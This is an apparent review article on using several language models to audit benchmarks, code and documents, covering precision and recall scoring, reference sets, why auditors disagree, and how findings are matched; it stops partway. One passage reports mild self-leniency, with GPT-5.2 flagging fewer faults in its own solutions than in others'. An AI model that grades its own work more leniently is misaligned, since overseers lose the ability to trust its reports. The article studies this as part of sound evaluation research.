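# Cross-model agreement and ensembles when several language models audit the same artifacts

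## What a multi-model audit is and how it is scored

In a multi-model audit, several large language models separately examine the same piece of work and list its faults. The work can be a change to a program, a document, a worked solution, or a task from a benchmark (a standard set of problems for measuring AI systems). ScienceAgentBench, for example, is a benchmark of 102 problems in scientific data analysis for AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. The instruction for its task 29 names the data file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution, the program whose output counts as the right answer, reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. If an agent follows the instruction, the grading script will compare its output with results from a different file.

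The mismatch survived several rounds of review by the benchmark's creators and nine subject-matter experts. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models check every task and reported twelve defects, including this mismatch. The creators confirmed all twelve. The ScienceAgentBench team then repaired the tasks, as Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *D3-Gym*. The retested agents' scores mostly changed by one or two tasks.

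Faults of this sort seem to be common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 alone to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged a major issue in 25.7% of them. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major issues, so some of the flags are false alarms.

Different models auditing the same artifacts return different lists of findings. Anyone who runs a multi-model audit therefore wants to know why the models differ, how to measure the difference, and whether a combined list is more useful than the list from one good model.

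### Terms and scores

An artifact is the thing being audited. An auditor is a language model together with its prompt and tools, and its backend is the particular model version it runs on, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the same prompt are two auditors. A run is one complete pass of one auditor over one artifact. It produces findings, each of which reports one fault and may be right or wrong. A defect is a fault that really exists. To score an auditor, researchers need a reference set (a list of known defects) and a way to decide whether a finding and a known defect describe the same fault.

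Recall is the share of known defects that the auditor found. Precision is the share of its findings that are real defects. Either number alone is easy to inflate, because an auditor can raise recall by reporting every suspicion, or precision by reporting only the few defects it is sure of. In the *CrossAudit* (2026) experiment, a GPT model and a Claude model checked thirty increments of work against a rulebook. The GPT auditor caught 41 of 43 defects under lenient scoring, but it also reported 113 findings to the Claude auditor's 63, and it blocked all thirty increments although only twenty contained a defect.

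The usual compromise is F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an auditor needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. The general form is F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more to precision. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lets users of its leaderboard for code-review tools set β themselves. The right setting depends on who reads the list. Tu and colleagues put recall first because a person checks their findings afterwards, and a false alarm takes a minute or so of that person's time, while a missed defect stays in the benchmark.

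In a toy audit, an artifact has exactly ten defects, numbered 1 to 10. Auditor A returns eight findings, of which six are real (defects 1 to 6). Auditor B returns fourteen, of which seven are real (defects 3 to 9). Both auditors find defects 3 to 6, only A finds 1 and 2, only B finds 7 to 9, and neither finds 10.

| Auditor | Scored against | Known defects found | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
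| A | all ten defects | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| B | all ten defects | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| A | defects 1 to 6 only | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| B | defects 1 to 6 only | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The lower half of the table is closer to real practice, where nobody knows every defect. Suppose the researchers know only defects 1 to 6, because they happened to check only A's findings. With the same findings as before, A now has perfect recall, while B's recall drops to two thirds, even though B found more real defects. The three real defects that B found outside the list (7, 8 and 9) count as false positives.

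### Where the list of known defects comes from

Good reference sets are scarce because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the experts who could list a benchmark's defects are usually the people who built it and overlooked them. Researchers have worked around this by planting errors, asking an artifact's authors to confirm what an auditor reported, or using experts' own revisions as the reference set.

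Recall is easiest to measure when the experimenter plants a known number of errors at known places and counts how many are found. But planted errors tend to be easier to catch than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked twelve models to judge hardware designs as correct or buggy. For 42 of the designs, it had both a real bug, left by a language model that wrote the code, and an artificial bug, made by altering a single operator. Across 504 judgments of each kind of bug, the models missed 28 real bugs and 9 artificial ones. Mahmud tentatively suggests that this is because a swapped operator changes one visible token, while a model's own bug lies inside code that the model generated to look right. The models gave only yes-or-no verdicts on whole designs, which is simpler than listing defects. But *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of research papers, where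 every system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted.

A second weakness of planting is that the artifact may already contain other defects. An auditor that correctly reports one of these loses precision because the report is counted as a false positive. Few studies check unmatched reports for real defects. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which plants defects in apps and has agents look for them, takes twenty unmatched reports per agent and checks each one against a replay of the agent's steps and the source code.

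Author confirmation avoids artificial errors. An auditor reports suspected defects, the people who made the artifact review them, and those they accept go on the list. Every entry is then a natural defect confirmed by someone competent to judge it. But the auditor's own reports help determine the list it is scored against, as A's did in the toy audit, and the list omits any defect that no auditor reported. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an auditing workflow to help repair Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and then scored the workflow against the repaired release, where it reached 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall. They acknowledge the problem, describing these figures as retrospective agreement with the release and making no claim of independent discovery.

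Expert revisions avoid this circularity if the experts work without the auditor's output. Wang and colleagues used a batch of fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. They split the relevant fixes into 21 separate issues, and their auditor had identified 14 of them exactly. Its precision against the same list was 58.3%, which they call a lower bound because the maintainers had not tried to fix everything. They also manually checked eleven findings on tasks outside the batch and fully confirmed 72.7% of them.

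Experts also miss issues, sometimes many. Zhang and colleagues examined a set of 136 issues that experts had labelled in 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). They also pooled the comments by twenty review tools that matched none of those issues, and counted 41 concerns that at least three independent tool families had raised. The count is weak evidence by itself because shared training could lead tools to the same mistake, but when the researchers inspected the top clusters, many were genuine bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had flagged. At least three of the expert comments in the set were wrong or debatable, including a complaint about a Python 3.13 feature in a project that targets Python 3.13.

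Precision measured against an incomplete list is therefore best read as a lower bound, and if the list contains errors, true precision may be lower than the measured figure. Some researchers don't report precision at all. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, reports only how many reference findings each reviewer recovered, because an unmatched comment may be valid.

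### BenchGuard

Tu and colleagues found the mismatched file name with a tool called BenchGuard. Their work is useful for studying disagreement because they gave five backends the same prompt and the same tasks. For each task, the tool gathers the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the configuration of the computing environment. Tu and colleagues call each of these an artifact, but here the artifact is the whole task. A reader can find a mismatch like the one in task 29 only by comparing files, not by reading the instruction alone.

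All of this goes to the model in a single call with a six-phase prompt. The model first works out what the task requires, then checks the reference solution, the evaluation script, the instruction and the environment in turn, and finally merges its notes into a list of findings. The prompt tells it to combine two findings if one repair would fix both, and to split a finding in two if part of it could be repaired without fixing the rest. The prompt supplies a taxonomy of 14 defect categories: three for the reference solution, five for evaluation, three for the instruction and three for the environment. If a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the model should attribute it to the instruction. Each finding includes a severity, a citation of the lines at fault and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the tool drops findings with confidence below 0.3. The tool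 also runs a few fixed, non-AI checks. In a second mode, the model is also given a program that an agent wrote for the task, as a hint about how a solver might read the instruction.

The backends were Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT and Claude models ran at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of each token least random. The two Gemini models ran once at temperature 1, so any difference between their results and the others' may be partly due to chance.

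Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on two benchmarks, whose reference sets are not equally good. For the 102 ScienceAgentBench tasks, the reference set is the twelve author-confirmed defects, which BenchGuard itself first found. A backend that recovers ten of the twelve can therefore repeat most of BenchGuard's earlier findings, but this doesn't show that it would find the same share of all the defects in the benchmark. Tu and colleagues say the set is "not an independent recall oracle".

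The other benchmark is BIXBench, a collection of bioinformatics problems, 50 of which were audited. Domain experts had revised 17 of these, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. In 21 of the issues, the question left out something the solver needed. This is the stronger test, with some qualifications. The revisions came from the company Phylo, and four of the six people behind BenchGuard list Phylo among their affiliations, so "independent" here means that the experts worked without BenchGuard's output. According to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), the reviewers removed some problematic questions, revised others, and deliberately left in ambiguities that a competent expert should be able to resolve. An auditor that flags one of those ambiguities gets no credit for it.

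A model also gets no credit for reporting a defect that the experts left out of their revisions. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution silently drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the question never mentions. All five backends reported this, but the expert revisions do not include it, so all five reports count as unmatched. In another task, the experts added a requirement that the answer be a decimal proportion, although the grader already accepted percentages, so the list of known issues also includes one that arguably was not a defect. For these reasons, Tu and colleagues avoid the word "precision" and report "finding alignment", the share of findings on the revised tasks that match a known issue exactly or in part. A language model does the matching.

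### Song's experiment

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, uses planted errors to test whether a reviewer from another developer catches problems that the model that wrote the text misses. The artifacts are thirty Korean texts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all thirty and, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Every artifact has a factual error, an internal contradiction, a failure to allow for the circumstances of use, a gap in what Song calls recoverability and a missing function.

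Each artifact is reviewed under ten conditions. In four, the model that generated the artifact reviews it, either in the original conversation, in a second pass in that conversation, as a sub-agent given the original request, or in a new session given only the artifact. In the other six, the reviewer is GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Each condition is run three times per artifact, for a total of 900 sessions.

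Song audited the records before analysing them and excluded 44 sessions, 14 of which were failed calls. The other 30 were one entire self-review run, in which 92% of the finding descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so nobody could be sure they were a model's unedited output. The remaining same-model records also lack raw output, and Song calls them unverified.

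The design has other limits. An outside reviewer differs from the generator in ability as well as origin, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The generator also chose the errors, which may help or hurt it as a reviewer, though nobody has measured the effect. If a reviewer correctly reports a defect that was there before the errors were planted, the finding counts as a false positive. An automatic matcher decides what counts as a hit, and Song did not check its decisions by hand. Song computes F1 for each session and then averages, so the published F1 for a condition differs from the F1 calculated from its published precision and recall. The experiment does include up to three runs per condition, so Song can compare a model's findings with its own findings from a run on another day. BenchGuard makes only one call per task and backend, so it does not allow this comparison.

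## Why models disagree about what counts as a defect

Two auditors can return different lists because one reports faults on weaker evidence, because they look for different faults, because they file the same fault under different headings, or because one of them is wrong about the facts. The kind of artifact and the harness (the software and instructions around the model) also matter. These causes need different remedies, so a stricter prompt won't help a model whose training data never mentioned the tool under review. The length of a list doesn't show which cause is responsible, so each one needs its own test.

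### Strictness

A strict auditor needs little evidence to report a defect. Two auditors can rank the same artifacts identically, from most to least suspicious, and still disagree about which ones are defective because one auditor is stricter.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), three models looked for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. One such shortcut is guessing a formula and checking it on a few cases instead of deriving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% of the solutions and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%.

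If strictness explains this gap, GPT-5.2's longer list should include almost all the solutions that Gemini or Claude flagged, and it does. All three auditors flagged the same 22.0% of the solutions, and at least two flagged 29.5%. The percentages all fit a base of 295 solutions, so the overlap can be calculated. Gemini or Claude flagged 88 solutions, and GPT-5.2 flagged 86 of them. An unrelated list as long as GPT-5.2's would have included about 41 of the 88. GPT-5.2 also flagged 51 solutions that neither of the others did.

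That doesn't show which auditor's threshold is right. Experts in the same project found shortcuts in 35.2% of 300 solutions, a rate between those of the two lenient auditors and the strict one. Under the strictest version of the audit rules, GPT-5.2 flagged 73% of a development set and agreed poorly with the experts, so Ren and colleagues gave it an earlier version of the rules.

Signal-detection theory offers a way to measure strictness separately from skill. It models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the share of defective artifacts that an auditor flags and F the share of clean artifacts that it flags. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, the two quantities of interest are

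d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the auditor separates defective artifacts from clean ones, and the criterion c measures how much evidence it needs. A lower c means a stricter auditor. Suppose one auditor flags 69% of defective artifacts and 16% of clean ones, while another flags 84% and 31%. Both have a d′ of 1.5, but c is 0.25 for the first auditor and −0.25 for the second. The second finds more defects only because it flags more of everything. The calculation needs artifacts that are known to be clean, and many audits have none.

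Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions in four long documents and kept clean versions as controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning had similar sensitivities (0.55 and 0.66) but very different criteria (2.29 and 0.96). Gemini reported about 2% of the contradictions and raised no false alarms, while Opus reported 26% and had a false-alarm rate of 9.4%. The result is a good illustration but weak evidence, because Fukui chose the analysis after seeing the data and Gemini's sensitivity is estimated from about three hits. Fukui also split each document among five agents, none of which received all of it, so results may differ in ordinary audits.

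Severity labels can also act as a threshold. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested auditors on 110 short Python functions that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, and on 150 that passed both. Auditors graded each finding as a blocker or advice. The table shows how many functions each of two models flagged at least once after reading every function eight times.

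| Auditor | Findings that count | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | blockers only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | blockers only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |

If only blockers count, Sonnet looks like a far weaker auditor than Terra. If any finding counts, Sonnet flags many more of both the defective and the correct functions than Terra does. Under this looser rule, which Dong had not planned in advance, both models flag defective functions about 1.7 or 1.8 times as often as correct ones, so neither is clearly better at telling them apart. The models' settings also differed. Sonnet ran at temperature 0 and its eight readings were nearly identical, while Terra's readings varied, which gave Terra more chances to add a flag. On a single reading,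 the gap in blockers was 10.1 points instead of 26.4.

Two Claude models show a similar trade-off in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of code reviewers. Haiku 4.5 reported 199 findings with a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.29, while Sonnet 4.6 reported 148 with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.25.

Sometimes the artifact doesn't settle what counts as a defect. Two models rated Dong's defective functions and agreed that in 68 entries the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests demanded. Across forty readings by six auditors, 43 of the 68 were flagged at least once. An auditor that flags such a function and one that passes it may both have read the specification correctly. However, no human checked the ratings, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that had designed the studies.

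### Attention to different faults

Differences in strictness alone don't explain BenchGuard's results on BIXBench, where the stricter backends should then have reported more faults of every type. The table shows each backend's findings by category for the 50 tasks, leaving out the five of BenchGuard's fourteen categories that had none.

| Category | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
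|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction omits something needed | 78 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 31 |
| Instruction contradicts something | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reference solution: wrong logic | 21 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 7 |
| Reference solution: wrong data handling | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grading: valid outputs not covered | 0 | 2 | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| Grading: differs from the instruction | 9 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Grading: judge bias | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
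| Grading: wrong tolerance | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Grading: unhandled randomness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 114 | 43 | 102 | 66 | 58 |

Differences in strictness alone cannot explain why the models' counts differ, because a stricter or looser threshold would move all of a model's counts in the same direction. Flash has the longest list of findings but none about unhandled randomness, where grading expects one fixed output from a computation whose results vary. Opus has 20 such findings, though its list is little more than half as long. Only GPT-5.4 reported judge bias, where the language model that grades answers rejects valid alternatives to the reference solution. In the largest category, however, every model except Flash has between 31 and 34 findings.

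These counts show what each model reports, which may differ from what it detects well. None of the 24 expert-identified issues concerns grading, so the list cannot confirm GPT-5.4's seven reports of judge bias or the three models' 36 reports of unhandled randomness.

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings that matched no expert revision. Of these, 46 of GPT-5.4's 78 and 22 of Opus's 45 were general complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm. Flash's 79 included 23 requests for information that the environment already supplied and 22 objections to defensible scientific choices. Only 24 of the 272 were about a concrete contradiction that would change an answer. Flash contributed four of these and every other model contributed five, and the 24 findings covered only five separate problems. The models thus differed mostly in their minor complaints, since their serious ones were nearly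 the same.

Models also differ somewhat in which confirmed defects they notice. When BenchGuard also supplied a program written by an agent, Opus identified the contaminated test data in task 78 of ScienceAgentBench, and the other four models missed it completely. In task 92, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the exact mismatch in column dimensions, while Opus pointed only to the right area. Two defects are too few to show that any model is better at finding a particular kind of defect.

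A better test is to compare recall by category against a shared reference set and see whether the models' ranking changes between categories. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, five models each found about 70% of the security bugs, but their recall on logic bugs ranged from 12.7% to 24.5%. Much of the variation between categories seems to come from the defects themselves. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark study of code review, found that the categories ranked similarly in difficulty for most models. In Song's comparison by error type, every reviewer likewise did best on factual errors and internal contradictions. GPT-5.4 also found more errors of all five types than a fresh session of the generating model did, which suggests it is a stronger reviewer overall rather than a specialised one.

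Models can also share a bias that no comparison among them would reveal. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that ten models reported in whole code repositories with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. No model found more than 20.8% of the fixed bugs, although a panel of language models judged most of the reported bugs to be real. The models tended to report local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete input handling and errors in the public interface.

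### Labels

Some differences in category counts arise only because models classify the same kind of defect differently. For example, one BIXBench reference solution includes sex as a covariate, but the question never mentions it. An auditor could call this an omission in the instruction or wrong logic in the solution. BenchGuard's rule assigns such cases to the instruction, yet Flash and GPT-5.4 put 21 and 19 findings under wrong logic, while the other models put between three and seven there.

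The counts alone do not show whether Flash and GPT-5.4 ignored the rule or found different faults. Flash reported more than twice as many omissions as any other model, so it was not simply moving omissions into the logic category. It may have split its findings more finely, since a question that leaves out both a filter and a threshold can count as one finding or two.

To isolate differences in labelling, researchers would have to match findings by root cause, ignoring their categories, and then compare the labels. The silent dropping of samples KL3 and WL3, which all five models reported, is a partial example. BenchGuard's taxonomy mentions dropped data under the solution's data handling, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Claude models have no findings in that category, so they must have filed this defect under a different one.

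Ren and colleagues compared Gemini's audit with the judgments of human experts. Gemini and an expert had both flagged 67 of the same solutions as shortcuts, but they chose the same type of shortcut for only 47.8% of them. Gemini put 45 of the 67 under "other", and the experts put 27 there. Comparing only the shortcut types would make Gemini and the experts seem to disagree far more than they did about which solutions were faulty.

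Other taxonomies may be easier to apply. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a panel of four models relabelled 18 defects that a single coder had already classified. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80 for category but 0.46 for severity. The sample is small, but the low figure for severity matters because many audits filter out less severe findings. Two auditors that agree on a fault and its category can still produce different lists if they disagree on its severity.

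### Gaps in knowledge

A model may report a fault because its training data lack a fact. In Song's experiment, reviewing models from other developers produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. Song attributes 187 of these (9.4%) to the reviewing model's training rather than to a fault in the text. In 136 of the 187, the reviewing model flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent, although the generating model's training had covered it.

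These figures are rough because Song sorted the findings by keyword and did not validate the result. The count also covers only reviewers from other developers, so there is no rate for Claude's reviews to compare it with. The outside reviewer may also be right. If the generating model had invented a tool, a second session of the same model might accept it, and an outsider would be correct to object. Checking the tool's documentation would settle such a case. To test whether missing knowledge caused the report, one could rerun the audit with the documentation in the prompt and see whether the report disappears.

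Missing knowledge can also make an auditor overlook a fault. One solution that Ren and colleagues studied included a supposedly exhaustive check that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. The auditor missed the error, which the expert found by doing the arithmetic. Their panel of three models caught 76% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues say that most of the remaining errors in physics and chemistry arose because the models could not redo the scientific work, a problem that rewording the prompt would not fix.

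Models make false statements when they misread an artifact, as well as when they lack knowledge. Dong gave auditors 140 data tables with no planted faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of them, and in at least 48 of those cases it made a claim that the file contradicts, such as a wrong row count or a missing column. A short script can catch errors like these.

### The kind of artifact

Which model reviews best may depend on the type of artifact. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 generated the artifacts and then reviewed them in a fresh session. It reached an F1 of 40.7% on Python code, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4, but only 24.5% on technical tutorials, against 42.1% for GPT-5.4. All six outside-model conditions scored higher on tutorials than all four same-model conditions. Song conjectures that a model reviewing its own code shares the programming patterns that produced it, and that an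 outside model brings different expectations to a document.

Claude seems to lead on code because it reports fewer findings that don't match a planted error. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). This part of the reversal therefore looks like another difference in strictness, although some of GPT-5.4's unmatched findings may be real defects that nobody planted.

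The gap on tutorials is larger, and scoring may explain part of it. Song's descriptions of the planted errors are in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews in the first run were in English. Song's automatic matcher looks for shared keywords, so it may have missed correct findings in the English reviews. The language mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the other same-model reviews were mostly in Korean and also scored poorly on tutorials.

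The results for presentation scripts are less stable. GPT-5.4 scored 15.4% when it saw the original request and 25.8% when it didn't, while Claude scored 20.7%, so which model ranks higher depends on the prompt. Each category has only ten artifacts, and Song gives no uncertainty intervals by category. Because one model generated all the artifacts, the experiment also cannot show whether Claude is good at reviewing code in general or only code that it wrote. Testing this would require every model to write artifacts of each kind and review those written by all the models.

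Dong's results suggest that a model's strictness changes with the kind of artifact, so its strictness on one kind may not predict its strictness on another. Over eight readings of correct scientific programs, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 36.0% of them and Haiku flagged 18.0%. Over four readings of the clean data tables, Haiku flagged 47.9% and Terra flagged only 2.9%.

### Harness, instructions and role

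A model's verdict can change with the tools it has. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests agents on coding tasks whose defects the benchmarks' creators later acknowledged. When given access to the harness, GPT-5.4 tended to attribute benchmark problems to its own code, while Gemini tended not to. This mistake is easy to make because when a solution fails a test, either the solution or the test may be wrong. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without harness access reveals the effect, whereas comparing two models under one harness would not.

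Extra evidence can help one model and hurt another. Tu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a program written by another agent and warned it not to assume that the program was correct. Its exact matches on ScienceAgentBench rose from 7 to 10 of the 12 known defects. On BIXBench, where they added a summary of an agent's work, Flash rose from 11 to 16 of the 24 known issues, but Opus fell from 13 to 8.

Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Dong added one sentence to an auditor's rulebook, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The auditor then flagged 25 of 56 defective functions, up from 10. The share of correct functions it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, although the uncertainty interval for that increase includes zero. In *CrossAudit*, two auditors interpreted the same rulebook differently, but the study tested only one pair of configurations,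 so their settings could explain the difference.

Instructions also define what the auditor should expect from the artifact. In another of Dong's experiments, each program solved one step of a scientific problem, but the task description began with the whole problem. Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, in some cases because they did not solve the entire problem, which was a reasonable objection given the description. When Dong rewrote the description around the single step, Terra flagged 36.0% of the same correct programs, but its recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

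Whether an auditor is judging its own work also matters. In tests by Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models' solutions, a gap they call mild self-leniency. GPT-5.2 was still harsher on its own solutions than the other two auditors, which flagged only 21.6% of them, so strictness had a larger effect here than any favouritism.

The gap of 6.6 points is hard to interpret. GPT-5.2's solutions may have contained fewer apparent shortcuts, and Ren and colleagues do not report how often the other two auditors flagged the remaining solutions. Both of GPT-5.2's figures are also below its overall rate of 46.4%, so they must come from a different sample or version of the audit. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), which audited the work of financial agents, detected no self-favouritism. But only two models produced that work,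 so each auditor could compare its own work with only one other model's. If one model's work is harder to audit, that difference can hide favouritism or look like it.

### Stable differences or noise

BenchGuard's category counts come from a single run of each backend, and only the Gemini models ran at temperature 1. That setting may partly explain why neither Gemini list includes randomness findings and why Flash's list is unusually long.

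Chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences among the GPT and Claude models, which all ran at temperature 0. BenchGuard audits each task in a separate call, so Opus's 20 randomness findings did not all come from one response. Smaller differences, such as three wrong-logic findings from Opus and seven from Sonnet, could easily change in another run. GPT-5.4's seven reports of judge bias may reflect a lasting tendency of the model or an effect of this prompt's wording. Repeated runs with all models at the same temperature, using more than one version of the prompt, would show which differences persist.

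## Deciding whether two findings describe the same defect

Auditors write their findings in free text, so counting the findings two lists share requires deciding which descriptions refer to the same defect. Suppose two auditors each return three findings. If a matcher matches two findings in one list to two in the other, the lists share two of four distinct defects, or 50%. With a stricter matcher that accepts only one of those pairs, they share one of five, or 20%.

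The effect on real audits can be just as large. Tu and colleagues report that on BIXBench, at least three of BenchGuard's five backends found 11 of the 24 expert-identified issues if only exact matches count, and 21 if partial matches count too.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on one production code base. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, they call matching the hardest part of scaling up such a study. Models often described the same root cause in different words or placed it on different lines, and some reports bundled several causes. At one stage, 84 candidate groups of reports had survived review, but a check against the full catalogue of findings showed that they contained 55 defects already on file and only 27 new ones. Each missed match turns one shared defect into two unshared ones, which makes auditors look more complementary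 than they are.

### What counts as one defect

BenchGuard's rules for combining and splitting findings also work as tests of what counts as one defect. Two findings are the same defect if one repair would remove both problems (the one-fix test), and separate defects if someone could repair one while the other remained (the split test).

One BIXBench question asks for an average density of CpG sites, places in DNA where a C is followed by a G. Suppose three auditors report the following:

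- The question doesn't say whether to compute one density for the whole genome or to average the densities of the chromosomes.
- The reference solution uses a particular kind of average that the question never specifies.
- The question doesn't say to leave out chromosomes that have no CpG sites.

Adding a phrase that names the intended average would resolve the first two complaints, so they are one defect, even though one auditor attributes it to the question and another to the solution. The missing rule about empty chromosomes would remain, so it is a separate defect. Tu and colleagues count two issues in this question.

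The choice of unit also changes the denominator of recall. Of the 17 BIXBench questions that the experts revised, 12 had one issue, 3 had two, and 2 had three. An auditor that finds one of the three issues in a question gets full credit if the unit is the question, but only a third if the unit is the issue.

Security researchers have used the same idea for years. The CVE Project (2016) proposed, in a draft of new rules for its public catalogue of vulnerabilities, counting vulnerabilities by whether they can be fixed independently instead of by type. Under MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, whoever assigns the entries considers whether a code fix could repair only that bug.

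The two tests can conflict because both depend on which repair one imagines. In the code base that Galea Curmi and Wilde studied, a caller could send the program's outgoing requests, with credentials attached, to a host of the caller's choice. An old route skipped validation, and the validation code checked only one spelling of a field and trusted local hosts whenever the list of trusted hosts was empty. A developer could patch each of these three problems separately, so they are three defects by the split test. They are one defect by the one-fix test, because a strict check on the final address just before the request goes out would cover all three. Galea Curmi and Wilde treat them as one defect, with the missing check as the root cause.

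A sensible convention for the one-fix test is to imagine the repair the maintainers would actually make. Without a convention like this, the test can merge any findings about the same question, since rewriting the whole question resolves them all.

### Matching by location and keywords

The cheapest matchers are fixed rules. Song's matcher compares each finding with every planted error in the artifact and adds up points:

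- 3 points if the finding cites the same line as the error, or 1 point if it cites a line within five lines of it
- up to 4 points for keywords, in proportion to the share of the error's keywords that appear in the finding
- 1 point if the finding gives the same error type

A finding counts as a match for the error with the highest score, as long as that score is at least 2. Citing the same line as the error earns 3 points, so location alone is enough for a match. For example, a reviewer that complains about a variable name on a line with a wrong constant gets credit for finding the wrong constant. If a reviewer explains the wrong constant correctly but cites only the section it appears in, it gets no points for location and must match half of the keywords, or a quarter of them and the right error type.

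The keywords come from Korean text, so Claude's English reviews could match them only on terms used in both languages, such as function names. The matcher can therefore give one review too much credit and another too little. Nobody has measured whether these errors cancel out, so Song describes the results as conditional on the matcher.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* uses stricter rules. A finding must cite the right file, overlap the right lines with a tolerance of five, and give a compatible type. These rules settle about 70% of cases. If the file is right but the line or type is not, Claude Opus 4.6 decides, and a partial match counts as half a hit. A finding that cites a different file counts as a false positive without further review. This last rule would work poorly for benchmark audits, where a defect is often a mismatch between two files. In task 29 of ScienceAgentBench, one auditor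 could cite the instruction and another the reference solution for the same wrong file name.

Matching findings on fixed details works better when those details nearly identify the defect. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two authors checked whether models' reports gave the same vulnerability class, web endpoint and parameter as public demonstrations of each vulnerability. They disagreed in fewer than five cases, but they reviewed the reports together, so this doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree.

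### Matching by type

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, crediting a finding if it names the same type of vulnerability as a known one, whatever file or line it cites. A model can get credit for a real SQL injection by reporting one in a harmless function elsewhere. Tal and colleagues expect a stricter scorer to lower their agreement figures. They identify findings that match no known vulnerability by type, file and line, so such a finding counts as new if the model cites a different line in its next run, whereas a matched finding still counts as the same one.

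Type matching can also miss true matches, because models label the same defect differently. Adding more conditions makes this worse. In a small security case study, Song required the same file, function and type, and the lists from different models overlapped by 15% on average. In the main experiment, the overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 41%. The 15% covers all findings, right or wrong, while the 41% covers only planted errors that the reviewers found. The artifacts and prompts also differed, so the gap doesn't show that the models agreed less in the case study.

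### Matching by a language model

A matching judge is a language model that reads two descriptions and decides whether they refer to the same defect. BenchGuard's judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares each finding with each known issue in the same task. It returns "aligned" if a single fix would resolve both, "partial" if the finding points to the right area but not the exact problem, and "unrelated" otherwise. The prompt favours matches by telling the judge to choose "partial" when it is unsure between "partial" and "unrelated".

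The table shows how many of the 24 BIXBench issues each backend found under a strict and a lenient count of the same verdicts.

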